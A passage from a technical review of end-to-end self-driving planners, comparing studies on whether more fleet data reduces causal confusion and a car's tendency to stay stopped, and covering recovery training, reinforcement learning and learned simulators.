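Only model A stalled, and predicting images fixed it. The other three models trained on paths alone kept improving, so the claim that such models saturate early is too general. All these figures are open-loop, from 100 difficult scenarios, and the collision rate in the same study comes from playing out a planned path rather than from letting the model drive. The study therefore can't settle whether closed-loop driving levels off. (Li and colleagues cite the NVIDIA study as finding steady closed-loop gains, which is the opposite of what it found.)

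In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained models first on nuPlan, a large set of ordinary driving, and then on the smaller and harder NAVSIM set. For two of the four models trained on paths alone, the nuPlan stage lowered the NAVSIM score, from 77.9 to 71.6 for the 7-billion-parameter version of the older design and from 68.7 to 62.2 for model A. They think the models had fitted nuPlan's typical manoeuvres too closely to adapt. The scenes in the two sets look alike but the drivers' actions differ, so a habit learned from one can mislead a model on the other. When image prediction was added to training, both vision-language-action models gained from the extra data.

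### The form of the plan

Much of the slowdown may come from how the network represents its plan. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) compared two planners in the CARLA simulator that used six cameras and learned by copying a rule-based driving program. They trained both on five datasets, each about twice the size of the last.

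One planner outputs a single plan and learns to keep it close to the demonstrator's. Where demonstrators sometimes go and sometimes wait, the plan that minimises the average error lies between the two. The other, a diffusion planner, refines random noise into a plan in steps, so each run produces one of the plans that a demonstrator might have chosen.

Both planners improved with each increase in training data on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short test routes with one hazard each. The single-plan version's gains slowed after about 8,000 training scenes, much as in the Li Auto study. The diffusion planner improved steadily up to the largest training set, and the finished system completed 72.7% of the routes successfully.

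Li and colleagues found something similar at a larger scale. They attached three kinds of output stage to the same model. On about 100,000 frames, the stage that outputs a single path scored best. On 70 million frames, it did worse on both path error and collisions than the other two, which can represent several possible paths. The best stage at that scale produces its path token by token, as Waymo's planner does.

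This could matter for inertia. In the invented red-light example, a planner that takes the likeliest action never sets off. One that draws a new plan every tenth of a second, with a 6% chance of "go" whenever it reads green, would set off after an average of about two seconds of green. But it would also run the red light in about 60% of stops, because it could draw "go" on any of the 15 frames in which it misreads the light.

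Holtz and colleagues' best system, which was trained on the most data, still runs red lights. These violations account for 19% of its failed runs, or about one run in twenty overall. In one example, the car set off from a pedestrian crossing once the people had crossed, although the light was still red. They interpret this as a sign of causal confusion, since a clear road usually coincides with permission to drive.

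They also reduced the problem without more data. Their planner originally used a map of the scene divided into 10,000 cells, and its attention often landed on distant or hidden cells that were irrelevant to the situation. When they compressed the map to 375 pieces, the success rate rose from 36% to 57%. Open-loop error barely reflected this improvement, falling only from 1.45 to 1.43 metres. Compressing the map further, to 240 pieces, lowered the success rate again. They suspect that the original planner had memorised landmarks, but a shorter input may just be easier to learn from.

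### Comparing these results with Waymo's

Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo reported that failures fell. The other three studies that let a model drive differ from theirs in almost every respect.

| | Baniodeh and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues | Naumann and colleagues | Holtz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What grew | Network and length of training | Recordings | Recordings | Recordings |
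| Main input | Tracked positions, road lines, traffic lights | Seven cameras, lidar, traffic lights | One camera | Six cameras |
| Own motion | Five seconds of history | Two seconds of history, present motion | Present motion only | Present speed |
| Form of plan | Sampled from many possible paths | Best-scored of several paths | One path | One plan, or sampled by diffusion |
| Images in the test | None | Rebuilt from real scenes | Rendered | Same simulator as training |
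| Test scenes | 30 seconds each, chosen for interest and variety | 100 scenes of about 10 to 30 seconds | Two highway scenarios | 220 short routes |
| What counts against the car | Collision, or much more or less progress than the human | Five weighted scores | Leaving the drivable area | Failing the route |
| Result | Failures fell | Gains slowed after 2 million clips | Flat after 256 hours | Slowed for one plan, steady for diffusion |

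The rising and flattening curves can both be right, because a larger network trained for longer may get more out of a fixed collection of data, while a network of fixed size gets little from a larger collection. But network size alone doesn't explain NVIDIA's plateau. The team tried larger planning parts and a larger image network, and the distance between failures stayed near 1 km. Those networks were still at the small end of Waymo's range, and none of the three camera studies enlarged the network and the collection together over a range like Waymo's and then tested the resulting model by having it drive.

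Of the differences that might explain why some planners levelled off, the form of the plan has the best experimental support, because Holtz and colleagues changed it while keeping the data and the rest of the network the same. Waymo's planner samples from many possible paths, and the two that levelled off don't. But Holtz and colleagues' datasets span only about a sixteenfold range and contain thousands of simulated scenes rather than millions of real ones, so the diffusion planner could still level off with more data.

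Image quality may have contributed to the slowdown. In the Li Auto and NVIDIA tests, a network trained on real camera images drove on artificial ones, and past some point better recognition of real scenes might not carry over. Waymo's planner didn't use images. But Holtz and colleagues trained and tested in the same simulator, and their single-plan version still improved more slowly as data grew, so a mismatch between images isn't necessary for a slowdown. Measuring each model's error on the rebuilt scenes, without letting it drive, would show how much the artificial images worsen its predictions.

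The results do not fit a copycat explanation, in which networks stop improving because they copy the car's last action. Waymo's networks had the longest record of the car's own movement and improved throughout, while NVIDIA's had none and stopped improving. Copying should have produced the opposite pattern. This is weak evidence about inertia, because Waymo adjusted each network's assertiveness before counting failures, and NVIDIA's scenarios gave the car no reason to stop.

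A lack of practice at recovering from drift could explain NVIDIA's result in particular. Holtz and colleagues randomly shifted and rotated the scene during training, so their planner practised from positions slightly off course. Naumann and colleagues mention recovery examples only as a possible remedy. Retraining the 8,192-hour model with this kind of practice would test the explanation directly.

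Differences in test scenes and failure definitions remain the hardest to account for, because each team used its own simulator and rules. Part of the disagreement may come from counting different mistakes, since a planner can improve at merging and still drift off a highway. Waymo's 84 networks, Li Auto's five and NVIDIA's ten have never been tested on the same scenes, and none of the four teams published a count of how often the car stayed stopped when the way was clear.

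## Tests of whether models use the wrong cues less as data grows

Better driving scores cannot show that a planner relies less on spurious cues, because the scores measure only what the car does. A planner may rarely hit pedestrians because it detects them and brakes, or simply because it plans to drive slowly, and either would raise its score.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, tested how much the published planner DiffusionDrive responds to pedestrians. With its speed input set to 8 metres per second, its planned path hit a nearby pedestrian in 7.6% of cases. When they erased the pedestrian from the image, the figure barely changed, to 9.2%. The planner was fairly safe mainly because it planned to travel about half as far as the human driver had.

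Erasing the pedestrian is a counterfactual test, which changes one element of a scene and checks whether the driving changes as it should. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, write one half of the requirement as

$$P\big(\pi(o) \mid \mathrm{do}(S=s,\, T=t)\big) = P\big(\pi(o) \mid \mathrm{do}(S=s,\, T=t')\big)$$

Here $S$ is everything that should affect the decision, such as the traffic light, and $T$ is everything else, such as the dashboard light in de Haan and colleagues' thought experiment. The $\mathrm{do}$ means that a tester sets these values directly instead of relying on recorded ones. The policy $\pi$ passes if its actions stay the same whenever only $T$ changes.

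A car that never moves also passes, so a full test must change something in $S$ too and check that the driving responds. To find out whether more data helps, researchers have to repeat the test on models trained on different amounts of data. Roelofs and colleagues (2022) and Jeon and colleagues (2026) did this with models that receive a list of road users instead of camera images.

### Planning from the car's own speed

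A small network with no camera input could compete with full planners on the nuScenes recordings, which was an early warning. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* reports an average path error of 0.29 metres for that network and 0.37 for the best camera-based planner. The network's collision rate was slightly higher (0.19% against 0.14%), but the difference was two or three samples out of 4,819. The Baidu researchers who built the network called it an impractical toy.

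*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* describes a more direct test, in which researchers altered the inputs to VAD one at a time. VAD is a camera-based planner that also receives the car's speed.

| Change to the input | Average path error (metres) | Object detection score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 45.5 |
| All camera images blank | 0.46 | 0 |
| Speed halved | 3.19 | 45.5 |
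| Speed set to zero | 6.16 | 45.5 |

With blank images, VAD detected nothing, but its path error grew by only 9 centimetres. A version with real images but no information about the car's own motion had an error of 1.25 metres. On this test, information about the car's motion reduced path error much more than the images did.

The last row is close to a test for inertia. The images were recorded as the human drove, often on an open road, and only the speed input indicates that the car is stopped. VAD planned to stay almost still, whereas a driver stopped on an open road would move off. The test isn't clean, because a planner should take its speed into account and VAD's training data never paired images with a speed that contradicted them. Still, the result is what one would expect from a network that had learned to stay stopped because the car is stopped.

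The benefit of cameras is clearer when the test counts other mistakes. The same researchers measured how often a planned path crossed the curb. The rate was 8.6% for driving straight at constant speed, 2.9% for a motion-only network, 2.5% for VAD and 1.6% for UniAD, another camera-based planner. But a planner can also do well on this measure by not moving, since a stationary car never reaches a curb. VAD with its speed set to zero crossed the curb in only 1.2% of cases.

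Later benchmarks use harder scenes. nuScenes is 73.9% straight driving, while *DriveE2E* (2025) recreates more varied real traffic in a simulator where the model drives. Baidu's motion-only network succeeded on 1% of its routes and had the worst driving score of five methods. It also had the largest open-loop error, so varied scenes expose the shortcut even without closed-loop driving. But such a benchmark shows only that the car's own motion isn't enough to pass. A planner with cameras could still rely on the car's speed in most scenes, and testing for that would require changing its inputs as the researchers did with VAD.

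### Deleting traffic that does not matter

In 2022, Roelofs and colleagues tested models by deleting irrelevant road users from Waymo's recordings. A robotics conference published the work in 2024. For one model, MultiPath++ trained to forecast all road users, they repeated the test with smaller training sets, which provided an early measurement of cue use at several data sizes.

| Share of training data | Forecast error (metres) | Average change after deletion (metres) | Change as a share of error |
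|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.222 | 0.448 | 37.0% |
| 20% | 1.039 | 0.386 | 37.2% |
| 50% | 0.947 | 0.266 | 28.0% |
| 80% | 0.901 | 0.236 | 26.2% |
| 100% | 0.900 | 0.226 | 25.1% |

Training on ten times as much data halved the change in metres. Some of that drop comes from the general gain in accuracy. The last column adjusts for this, and the figure there fell by about a third. The last doubling of the data lowered it by about three percentage points. If every further doubling did the same, reaching 5% would take about 120 times the full training set. A fleet could supply that much data, but the column gives little reason to expect such steady progress.

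Targeted changes to the training examples did about as well as doubling the data. When Roelofs and colleagues randomly deleted stationary road users, such as parked cars, during training, the average change fell from 0.226 to 0.183 metres and the forecast error from 0.900 to 0.819. Randomly deleting any bystanders also reduced the average change but made the forecasts less accurate. They suspect that deleting only stationary road users worked better because a parked car is less likely to matter than a moving one. In a separate comparison, deleting road users that human labellers had marked as irrelevant gained little, from 38.0% to 37.0%.

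The deletion test probably overstates how much the models relied on false cues. Most road users in a scene were irrelevant, so deleting them all left an unusually empty street. Roelofs and colleagues also tried deleting only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones. The average change across their models was 0.051 metres, compared with 0.145 metres when they deleted the relevant ones. So the models distinguished the two groups, though imperfectly. The human labels are also cautious, since 24% of the road users marked as relevant had only one of the five votes.

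### Removing all the other vehicles

Jeon and colleagues studied the same question in models that drive. They also used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which has more than 400,000 nine-second scenes. They kept about 90,000, dropping those with traffic lights or overpasses because their simulator could not handle them.

They compared three kinds of model. The first was a behavioural cloning policy with 1.4 million parameters, trained on between 100 and 80,000 scenes. The second learned by reinforcement learning, practising in the simulator for rewards, on up to 10,000 scenes. The third was SMART, a published model that predicts the paths of many vehicles at once. Eighty thousand scenes come to 200 hours, twice what Codevilla and colleagues used, though each scene contains several vehicles to copy.

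The table shows how the cloned policy drove in unseen scenes.

| Training scenes | Reached its goal | Left the road | Hit a vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 35% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 11% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 62% | 7% | 7% |
| 80,000 | 59% | 7% | 7% |

Its driving stopped improving at around 10,000 to 20,000 scenes. The policy that had practised in the simulator reached its goal in 99% of cases after 10,000 scenes and hit a vehicle in 2%.

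Jeon and colleagues then took 10,000 held-out scenes and randomly removed some or all of the other vehicles. With all the others gone, both the cloned policy and the practised one left the road more often and made less progress towards the goal, even though an empty road should be easier, with nobody to hit or wait for. The drop in performance shrank as the training set grew, and they conclude that larger datasets partly solve the problem.

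The policies may have used other cars to work out where the road goes, as Roelofs and colleagues suspected their forecasting models did. Or an empty road may have been unfamiliar, because Waymo's dataset favours scenes with several vehicles. In one example, the car, driving alone, left the road after about four seconds, and its plan then stopped pointing at the goal. With traffic present, the same policy had a collision after about six seconds but still planned a path to the goal afterwards. Jeon and colleagues think the lack of solo driving in the data explains the difference. In either case, more recordings should help, because a larger sample contains more nearly empty roads. One would expect this gradual improvement when a cue and its cause don't always occur together.

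### What the networks encode about nearby vehicles

Jeon and colleagues tested what the policies had learned with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read one fact from a network's internal values. If a probe succeeds, the network holds that fact in an accessible form. They divided the 100-metre by 100-metre area around the car into 64 cells and trained probes to predict which cell another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. They also trained the same probes on the raw input as a baseline.

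On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, probes for the positions of other road users scored higher on the cloned policy's internal values than on the raw input, by 0.020 after training on 100 scenes, 0.070 after 10,000 and 0.061 after 80,000. These gains are real but small, and the total score stayed below 0.10. Probes for the car's own future position scored above 0.50, so the network encoded much more about where the car was going than about where other road users were.

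More data changed which vehicles the policy tracked. After training on 100 scenes, the probe's advantage over the raw input had little to do with how close a vehicle would soon be to the car. After 10,000 and 80,000 scenes, the advantage was concentrated on vehicles that would soon be near the car, so the policy had learned to ignore distant traffic. But among the nearby vehicles, it did not distinguish those approaching from those moving away.

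Jeon and colleagues compared the probe's signal around the car before simulated collisions with its average over whole episodes. The cloned policy's signal was weak and spread out four, three and two seconds before impact, and became strong near the car only in the last second. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour and braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, needs about 1.7 seconds to stop, so a warning in the last second comes too late for it to stop. The reinforcement learning policy had far fewer collisions, but its signal followed a similar pattern in them.

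The collisions are a biased sample because a policy that detects a danger early enough will usually avoid a collision. The analysis therefore helps explain the crashes but provides little evidence of how often the policies anticipate danger. Jeon and colleagues also don't break the analysis down by training data, so it doesn't show whether the signal comes earlier as data grows.

### Correcting a wrong prediction

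A probe can find information that a network never uses. To check whether predictions about other vehicles affected the plan, Jeon and colleagues edited them inside the network:

$$g'_o = g_o + \frac{\alpha}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} w^{s}_{l}$$

Here $g_o$ is the network's internal description of another vehicle $o$, $w^{s}_{l}$ is the direction that the probe associates with that vehicle being in cell $l$ at future time $s$, $S$ is the set of future times, and $\alpha$ controls the strength of the edit. The edit makes the network represent the vehicle as heading for cell $l$. A second probe, in a later layer, shows whether the car's own plan has changed.

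They made two kinds of edit. The first put the other vehicle on a conflicting course, to see whether the plan changed suitably. The second replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one, to see whether the plan improved.

| Model | Conflict added, plan adapted | Prediction corrected, plan recovered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 |
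| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 |

The edits changed the cloned policy's plan in 36 of 59 cases, which is good evidence that its predictions about other vehicles influence where it intends to go. It is weaker evidence that better predictions would make the policy safer, because only 16 of the edits corrected a mistake and only half of those worked. The probe also read these plans from inside the network, and nobody let the edited network drive.

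In the first kind of test, the cloned policy failed mostly when it needed to speed up. It sped up in only 4 of the 15 cases that called for it, but changed its route in 20 of 23 and slowed down in 4 of 5. The practised policy sped up in 11 of 16 cases that called for it, and SMART in 13 of 18. The cloned policy's pattern looks a lot like inertia, but the sample is small, and a modest increase in speed might not show because each cell is 12.5 metres wide.

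These experiments can't settle what happens with fleet data. They leave out traffic lights, where inertia matters most. The networks are near the small end of the range that Baniodeh and colleagues tested at Waymo, so a larger one might have kept improving past 20,000 scenes. They also received exact positions and a goal, not camera images.

### Erasing pedestrians from camera images

Yang and colleagues ran the best recent test of camera-based models. They tested six released planners on a few hundred real frames with a pedestrian close to the car's path. In separate copies of each frame, they erased the pedestrian and filled in the background, or darkened the picture to look like night, which should leave the correct plan largely unchanged. A separate detector found the pedestrian in all the original images, 8.5% of those with the pedestrian erased, and 89.9% of the darkened ones.

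| Planner | Training data | Planned distance relative to the human's | Path hits pedestrian at 8 m/s, visible / erased | Effect of erasing relative to darkening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | nuPlan | 0.50 | 7.6% / 9.2% | 0.23 |
| LTF | nuPlan | 0.79 | 9.9% / 10.7% | 0.23 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | nuPlan | 0.88 | 3.1% / 6.1% | 0.47 |
| SimLingo | CARLA simulator | 2.19 | 40.5% / 36.6% | 0.23 |
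| AutoVLA | nuPlan, nuScenes | 1.01 | 32.1% / 29.8% | 0.44 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | NVIDIA fleet data, public sets | 1.13 | 11.2% / 11.2% | 0.25 |

Every planner changed its path less when the pedestrian was removed than when the scene went dark. Three of them planned higher speeds in the dark, DiffusionDrive by 37%. The last row is the most relevant to fleet data because Alpamayo 1.5, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA, was trained partly on data from the company's own fleet. It was the steadiest of the six when the pedestrian required no reaction, but its path hit the pedestrian equally often whether or not the pedestrian was in the picture. One model that differs from the others in many ways can't show what the fleet data contributed, but training on that data did not produce a clear response to a person in the way.

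On a second set of 246 scenes from Singapore, Yang and colleagues found 787 cases across the six planners in which the plan made without the pedestrian would have passed within a metre of that person. Including the pedestrian moved the plan by at least half a metre and added at least half a metre of clearance in only 15 of these cases (1.9%).

The 1.9% may partly reflect the planners' reliance on speed. The recorded car was standing still in most of these scenes, so Yang and colleagues gave the planners false speeds of 4 and 8 metres per second to create a need to react. The images then contradicted the speed, as in the VAD test, and a planner that relies on its speed input will plan to continue at that speed regardless of who is in front. At the true speeds there were only 53 such cases and one genuine avoidance, which is the same rate but from a very small sample. The test is also open-loop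 and covers only 2.5 seconds, while a real car replans many times a second and might still brake later.

### Asking a model for its reasons

Vision-language-action models can also explain themselves in words, so asking them seems an easier way to find out what they rely on. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked ten driving models and three general-purpose ones 7,285 questions about scenes from nuScenes. The questions distinguish between things that affect the car now, such as a green light, things that could soon affect it, such as a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, and things that don't matter, such as a parked van.

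The best model, a general-purpose one, answered 70.6% of questions correctly, compared with 45.8% expected from guessing. Four models scored below chance. Alpamayo 1.5 got 36.9%, about 34 points less than the general model it was built from. Chembu and colleagues compared four such pairs and found a loss in each, the smallest about 2 points. They attribute the differences in loss to how developers rewarded the models in the last stage of training, not to scale. Some of the loss may come from formatting errors, because they marked answers in the wrong format as wrong, and ignorance alone does not easily explain a score below chance.

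The more important finding is that the models' answers were almost unrelated to their driving. Across the 13 models, the correlation between accuracy on the questions and error in the planned path was −0.1. In one scene, replacing Alpamayo's written reasoning with reasoning that called for different behaviour did not change its path. The explanations that Tesla's engineers can request from the driving network may have as little connection to its steering. Adding language to a planner can also raise its scores, but *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) warns that standard driving metrics can't show whether such gains come from causal reasoning or from a new shortcut based on the words.

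### A test for the stuck car

The two experiments that varied the amount of data both removed other road users. Neither changed the car's own history, a brake light or a traffic light, so they provide only indirect evidence about inertia. A direct test would use recordings in which a driver pulls away at a green light. It would keep the images of the light and the road but vary how long the car appears to have been standing. The test would be run on copies of one model trained on, for example, ten thousand, a million and a hundred million clips. If data cures inertia, the standing time should affect the model's driving less as the number of clips grows.

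Testing a single plan requires only edited inputs, though the edits must cover the past camera frames as well as the speed. Letting the model keep driving after the edit is harder, because something has to generate what happens next. Testers increasingly use a world model to generate the video, but *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) points out a flaw: such a model usually receives only the frames before the change and then produces one plausible future. If a car emerged from a side street in the recording, it would still have emerged had the driver acted differently, yet the generated future may leave it out. Similarly, a light that turned green in the recording might stay red in the generated video, and the tester would then score a car as stuck when it was right to wait.

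## Training methods used alongside fleet data

To run the stuck-car test fairly, a company would have to keep its training method fixed while its collection of clips grew, and none of the leading companies does this. Tesla chooses its clips, tests its planner in a simulator and can train it there. Wayve and NVIDIA also build simulators for their driving models, and Waymo checks every planned path with separate software before the car follows it. Measuring how much of an improvement came from the extra clips requires an experiment that varies the data and the method separately, and few teams have published one.

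### Hiding the car's past motion

Waymo's researchers found early that imitating expert drivers has limits. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a planner on about 30 million examples from some 60 days of expert driving, about 14 times the 100 hours that Codevilla and colleagues used a year later. The planner received top-down images of the map, traffic lights, other road users and the route, along with a trail of dots showing the car's positions over the last eight seconds. From these it predicted the car's path for the next two seconds.

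The trail of dots showing the car's past positions is a spurious cue for stopping. Drivers slow down before they stop, so in the recordings, bunched dots predict a stop about as well as the stop sign does. A network that relies on the dots will stop only if it is already slowing, and when it drives by itself, nothing makes it start to slow. Bansal and colleagues therefore deleted the trail from a random half of the training examples, so that the network had to learn to stop from other cues.

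ChauffeurNet targets copycat behaviour directly by hiding the car's past positions in half of its training examples. Its results don't show how much this helped, because all five versions of the planner it compared were trained this way. The final version did pass an early counterfactual test, behaving correctly in 20 simulated scenes with and without a stop sign and in 20 with and without other vehicles. Neither set of scenes changed the car's own history, which is the cue that hiding past positions is meant to weaken. The training data also excluded long standstills, which by itself makes "stay stopped" a less reliable rule.

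Hiding the trail in half of the training examples has a limited effect, because the network still has the trail when it drives and can learn one rule for examples with it and another for examples without it. Hiding the trail forces the network to learn to read stop signs, which helps if it would not otherwise have learned to. In the invented red-light example, however, the network already reads the light as well as it can. It stays stopped because its own standstill outweighs a green reading, and this remains true whenever the trail is visible.

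The evidence is stronger for withholding such an input altogether. *DriveMLP* (2026) reports that Diffusion Planner, a recent planner trained by imitation, loses nearly 10 percentage points in closed-loop driving when it receives extra information about the car's own state.

Some developers instead withhold certain inputs until later in training. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a camera-only planner trained in three stages. The network first learns to perceive the road without the car's speed as an input. It then receives the speed and learns to drive. In the last stage, it also receives three points on the route ahead, but the developers delete each point with a probability of 91%, so about three-quarters of the examples contain none. With the same computing budget, this worked better than supplying the route points from the start.

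KE:SAI used about 1,800 hours of public recordings. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 used 80,000 hours, 44 times as much, and scored lower in AlpaSim, the simulator NVIDIA released with it. The two planners differ in nearly every respect, and KE:SAI's data included about seven hours of AlpaSim's own training scenes, so the result does not isolate the effect of the three stages. It shows only that 44 times the data did not make up for the other differences.

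### Showing the model how to recover

Bansal and colleagues treated covariate shift separately. They took recorded drives, moved the middle point of the car's path by up to half a metre, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve back to the human's course, so that the network could learn to return to the lane. They also added penalties for hitting things and leaving the road. Since some of the altered paths ended in collisions, the network trained on situations that the recordings did not contain.

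They tried each version of the planner 20 times in each of several simulated situations.

| Version | What changed | Returned to the lane after starting off-centre | Hit a parked car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Copying, with past motion hidden in half the examples | Never | About half the time |
| 1 | Version 0 plus altered paths | At least half the time | About half the time |
| 2 | Version 1 plus penalties | At least half the time | About half the time |
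| 3 | Version 2 with half the weight on copying | Always | About half the time |
| 4 | Version 2 with copying switched off for a random half of examples | Always | 10% |

Bansal and colleagues trained every version on the same 30 million examples, so the altered paths and penalties fixed a fault that the data alone had not. They did not test larger datasets, and ten times as many recordings might have contained enough recoveries to help. NVIDIA's later experiment makes that doubtful, since its planner left the road about once a kilometre whether it had trained on 256 hours or 8,192.

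Version 4 drove far better than the other versions, but version 0 came closer to the human's path on 10,000 recorded examples. Version 4 still occasionally got stuck when squeezing past obstacles at low speed, and Bansal and colleagues did not test whether inertia was the cause.

### Adding rewards

Altered paths cover only the mistakes that developers think of. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises in a simulator for rewards, exposes it to its own mistakes, so any habit of repeating the last action has consequences during training. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined this with copying, using more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Their objective has two parts:

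$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

The training objective has two parts, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The first is the reward $R$ that the policy $\pi$ collects in simulation, discounted by $\gamma$ so that later rewards count for less. $R$ is negative when the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge, and zero otherwise. The second part trains the policy to imitate the recordings $\mathcal{D}$.

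Lu and colleagues varied both the training method and the data. They had 6.4 million ten-second segments and used a classifier to pick the hardest 10% and hardest 1% from a separate pool of 4 million. The classifier estimated how likely one of Waymo's planners was to crash, or nearly crash, in each segment. The table gives the share of runs in the hardest 1% of test scenes that ended in a collision or off the road.

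| Method | All 6.4 million segments | Hardest 10% (400,000) | Hardest 1% (40,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 9.74% | 5.79% | 7.66% |
| Copying in closed loop, without rewards | 7.28% | 4.21% | 4.24% |
| Copying plus rewards | 3.72% | 2.59% | 3.61% |

Imitation learning did better with a sixteenth of the data because those driving segments were harder, and adding rewards then more than halved the remaining failures. Imitation plus rewards on 40,000 segments had a failure rate of 3.61%, compared with 9.74% for imitation alone on 6.4 million, so for these collisions the training method mattered more than a 160-fold difference in data volume. The three methods used somewhat different networks, and results varied between training runs by up to about one percentage point, but the gap is too large for these differences to explain.

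The study's results are much less encouraging about inertia. A car that stands at a green light with nobody within a metre of it gets a reward of zero, which is the highest available. Only the copying term pushes it to move, and copying is what produces inertia. The planner with the fewest failures in the table covered 88% of the distance the human had driven, compared with 98% for copying alone on the same segments. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance with little loss of safety, but a large one made the driving worse. Lu and colleagues did not count how often the car stayed stopped when it could have gone.

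Their simulator also replayed other road users from the recordings, so they could not react to the car. The researchers sorted 40 failures of the planner trained with rewards by cause. In 15 of them, a replayed road user ran into the car after it had left the human driver's path.

The more recent *DriveMLP* also reports that a small network trained by reinforcement learning in a similar simulator needed less data than the best imitation learning methods and handled disturbances to its actions better. NVIDIA's AlpaGym toolkit lets other developers further train its Alpamayo models by reinforcement learning in simulation.

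### Training camera-based models in a simulator

Lu and colleagues could simulate driving by moving boxes around a map, but simulating driving for a camera-based model requires images of the road from places the recording car never went, which recordings alone do not contain.

Developers can create training examples of steering back toward the lane centre by warping a recorded frame so that the car appears half a metre further left. Warping leaves smears and gaps in the image, and these appear mostly in examples where the right response is to steer back, so a network can learn to steer back whenever it sees them. The remedy thus introduces a new spurious cue, which is useless on the road because real camera images don't have these artifacts.

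A learned world model generates the whole frame, so simulated drift need not leave marks as obvious as those in warped frames. Given a later frame from the real drive as a destination, the model can also generate a path back to where the human went, which becomes the training target. Openpilot's developers have trained the open-source driver-assistance system's driving policy with both warped frames and a world model, and have run the trained policies in real cars.

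*Lao Siji* (2026) measures what closed-loop training adds to openpilot, using 3D reconstructions of real scenes instead of a world model. The policy drove through the scenes, trained on the results, and drove again, for five rounds. On a test of 433 scenes, this raised its score by 0.142 over offline training, with most of the gain in the first two rounds. Examples of the policy correcting its own mistakes accounted for most of the improvement, since removing them from the final training lowered the score by 0.117. Training the policy to directly copy the human recordings of the same scenes lowered the score.

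The method reduced only certain errors. In every training variant, the car still hit something in front of it in 12 to 18 scenes. The method gave the policy no target for slowing down, so it could teach steering but little about braking. It also does not address starting from a stop.

Simulated scenes seem to help most where recorded data is scarce. *DriveZero* (2026) added them to the training of a camera-based planner and tested it on NAVSIM v2, a benchmark that scores a plan on a recorded scene and then again from nearby positions the car might have reached. The planner's score fell by 1.8 points on the recorded scenes and rose by 8.3 points from the nearby positions.

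### The simulators at Tesla, Wayve and Waymo

In the talk transcribed in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy described a simulator that Tesla trains on the same selected clips as its driving network. Given a scene and the driving network's action, the simulator generates the video that the car's cameras would record next. Engineers can connect the two in a closed loop to test a new driving network on old incidents or harder versions of them. Elluswamy said Tesla could also use the simulator for reinforcement learning, but he did not compare FSD with and without that training.

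Wayve's first GAIA simulator, *GAIA-1* (2023), generated new driving video from video, text and driving actions. Kendall called it "ideal for research, training and validation" in the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. Later versions give engineers more control and are intended more for testing.

| Simulator | What goes in | What comes out | Uses that the company describes |
|---|---|---|---|
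| Tesla's neural simulator | The present scene and the car's next action | Video from the car's cameras | Testing; reinforcement learning |
| GAIA-1 | Video, text and actions | Driving video | Research, training and validation |
| GAIA-2 | The car's motion, other road users, surroundings, road layout | Video from several cameras | Development, training and testing |
| GAIA-3 | Scenes with requested changes, such as a dangerous event or another car's cameras | Driving video | Testing and validation |
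| Waymo World Model | Driving actions, road layout, traffic light states, written instructions | Camera and lidar data | Testing rare events before cars meet them |

The *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) covers driving in Britain, the United States and Germany. GAIA-3 followed in December 2025 with 15 billion parameters and about ten times as much training data, according to EVMagz. Wayve says its simulated tests closely match results on real roads, ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports. Wayve and the University of Warwick are studying whether such models can be used in formal safety evaluation, which is still an open question.

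kashyap7x, in *World Modeling for Physical AI*, argues that the simulators of NVIDIA, Wayve and Waymo are all heading towards closed-loop training. For Tesla, Wayve and Waymo, there is no published ablation that shows what such training does to inertia, or to any other form of causal confusion.

A learned simulator could itself introduce causal confusion. In recordings, cars at a red light almost never set off until it turns green. A simulator trained on these recordings might learn that setting off makes the light turn green, and a planner trained in that simulator would learn that running a red light works. Controlling the light directly removes this risk. Waymo (2026) says its engineers can set the state of the traffic signals in its world model. This would also let them run the stuck-car test on camera images, but Waymo has not published such a test.

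### Waymo's critic and its check on the planner

In August 2026 Waymo described how it combines such tools. Other traffic in its simulations reacts to the car, which makes reinforcement learning possible. An AI system called the Critic looks for bad driving in the millions of miles Waymo's cars drive each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles. Automatic labelling systems then sort the relevant recordings, and Waymo retrains its models on them and tests the result in simulation.

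Waymo's cars drive themselves, so their recordings can include long waits at green lights, which clips of human drivers lack. The Critic could flag these waits, but each recording would still need to be paired with a correct response. Waymo gives no figures for how often the Critic finds stuck cars or how much retraining on its findings helps.

The onboard validation layer checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. It acts on the planned path, whatever caused the error, so it ought to step in if a confused planner fails to brake for a pedestrian. It would probably allow a plan to stay still at a green light, since that risks no collision. The layer also makes Waymo's road record harder to interpret, because a fall in collisions could come from a better planner or a better check. Waymo does not say how often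 the layer overrules the planner, which would help distinguish these explanations.

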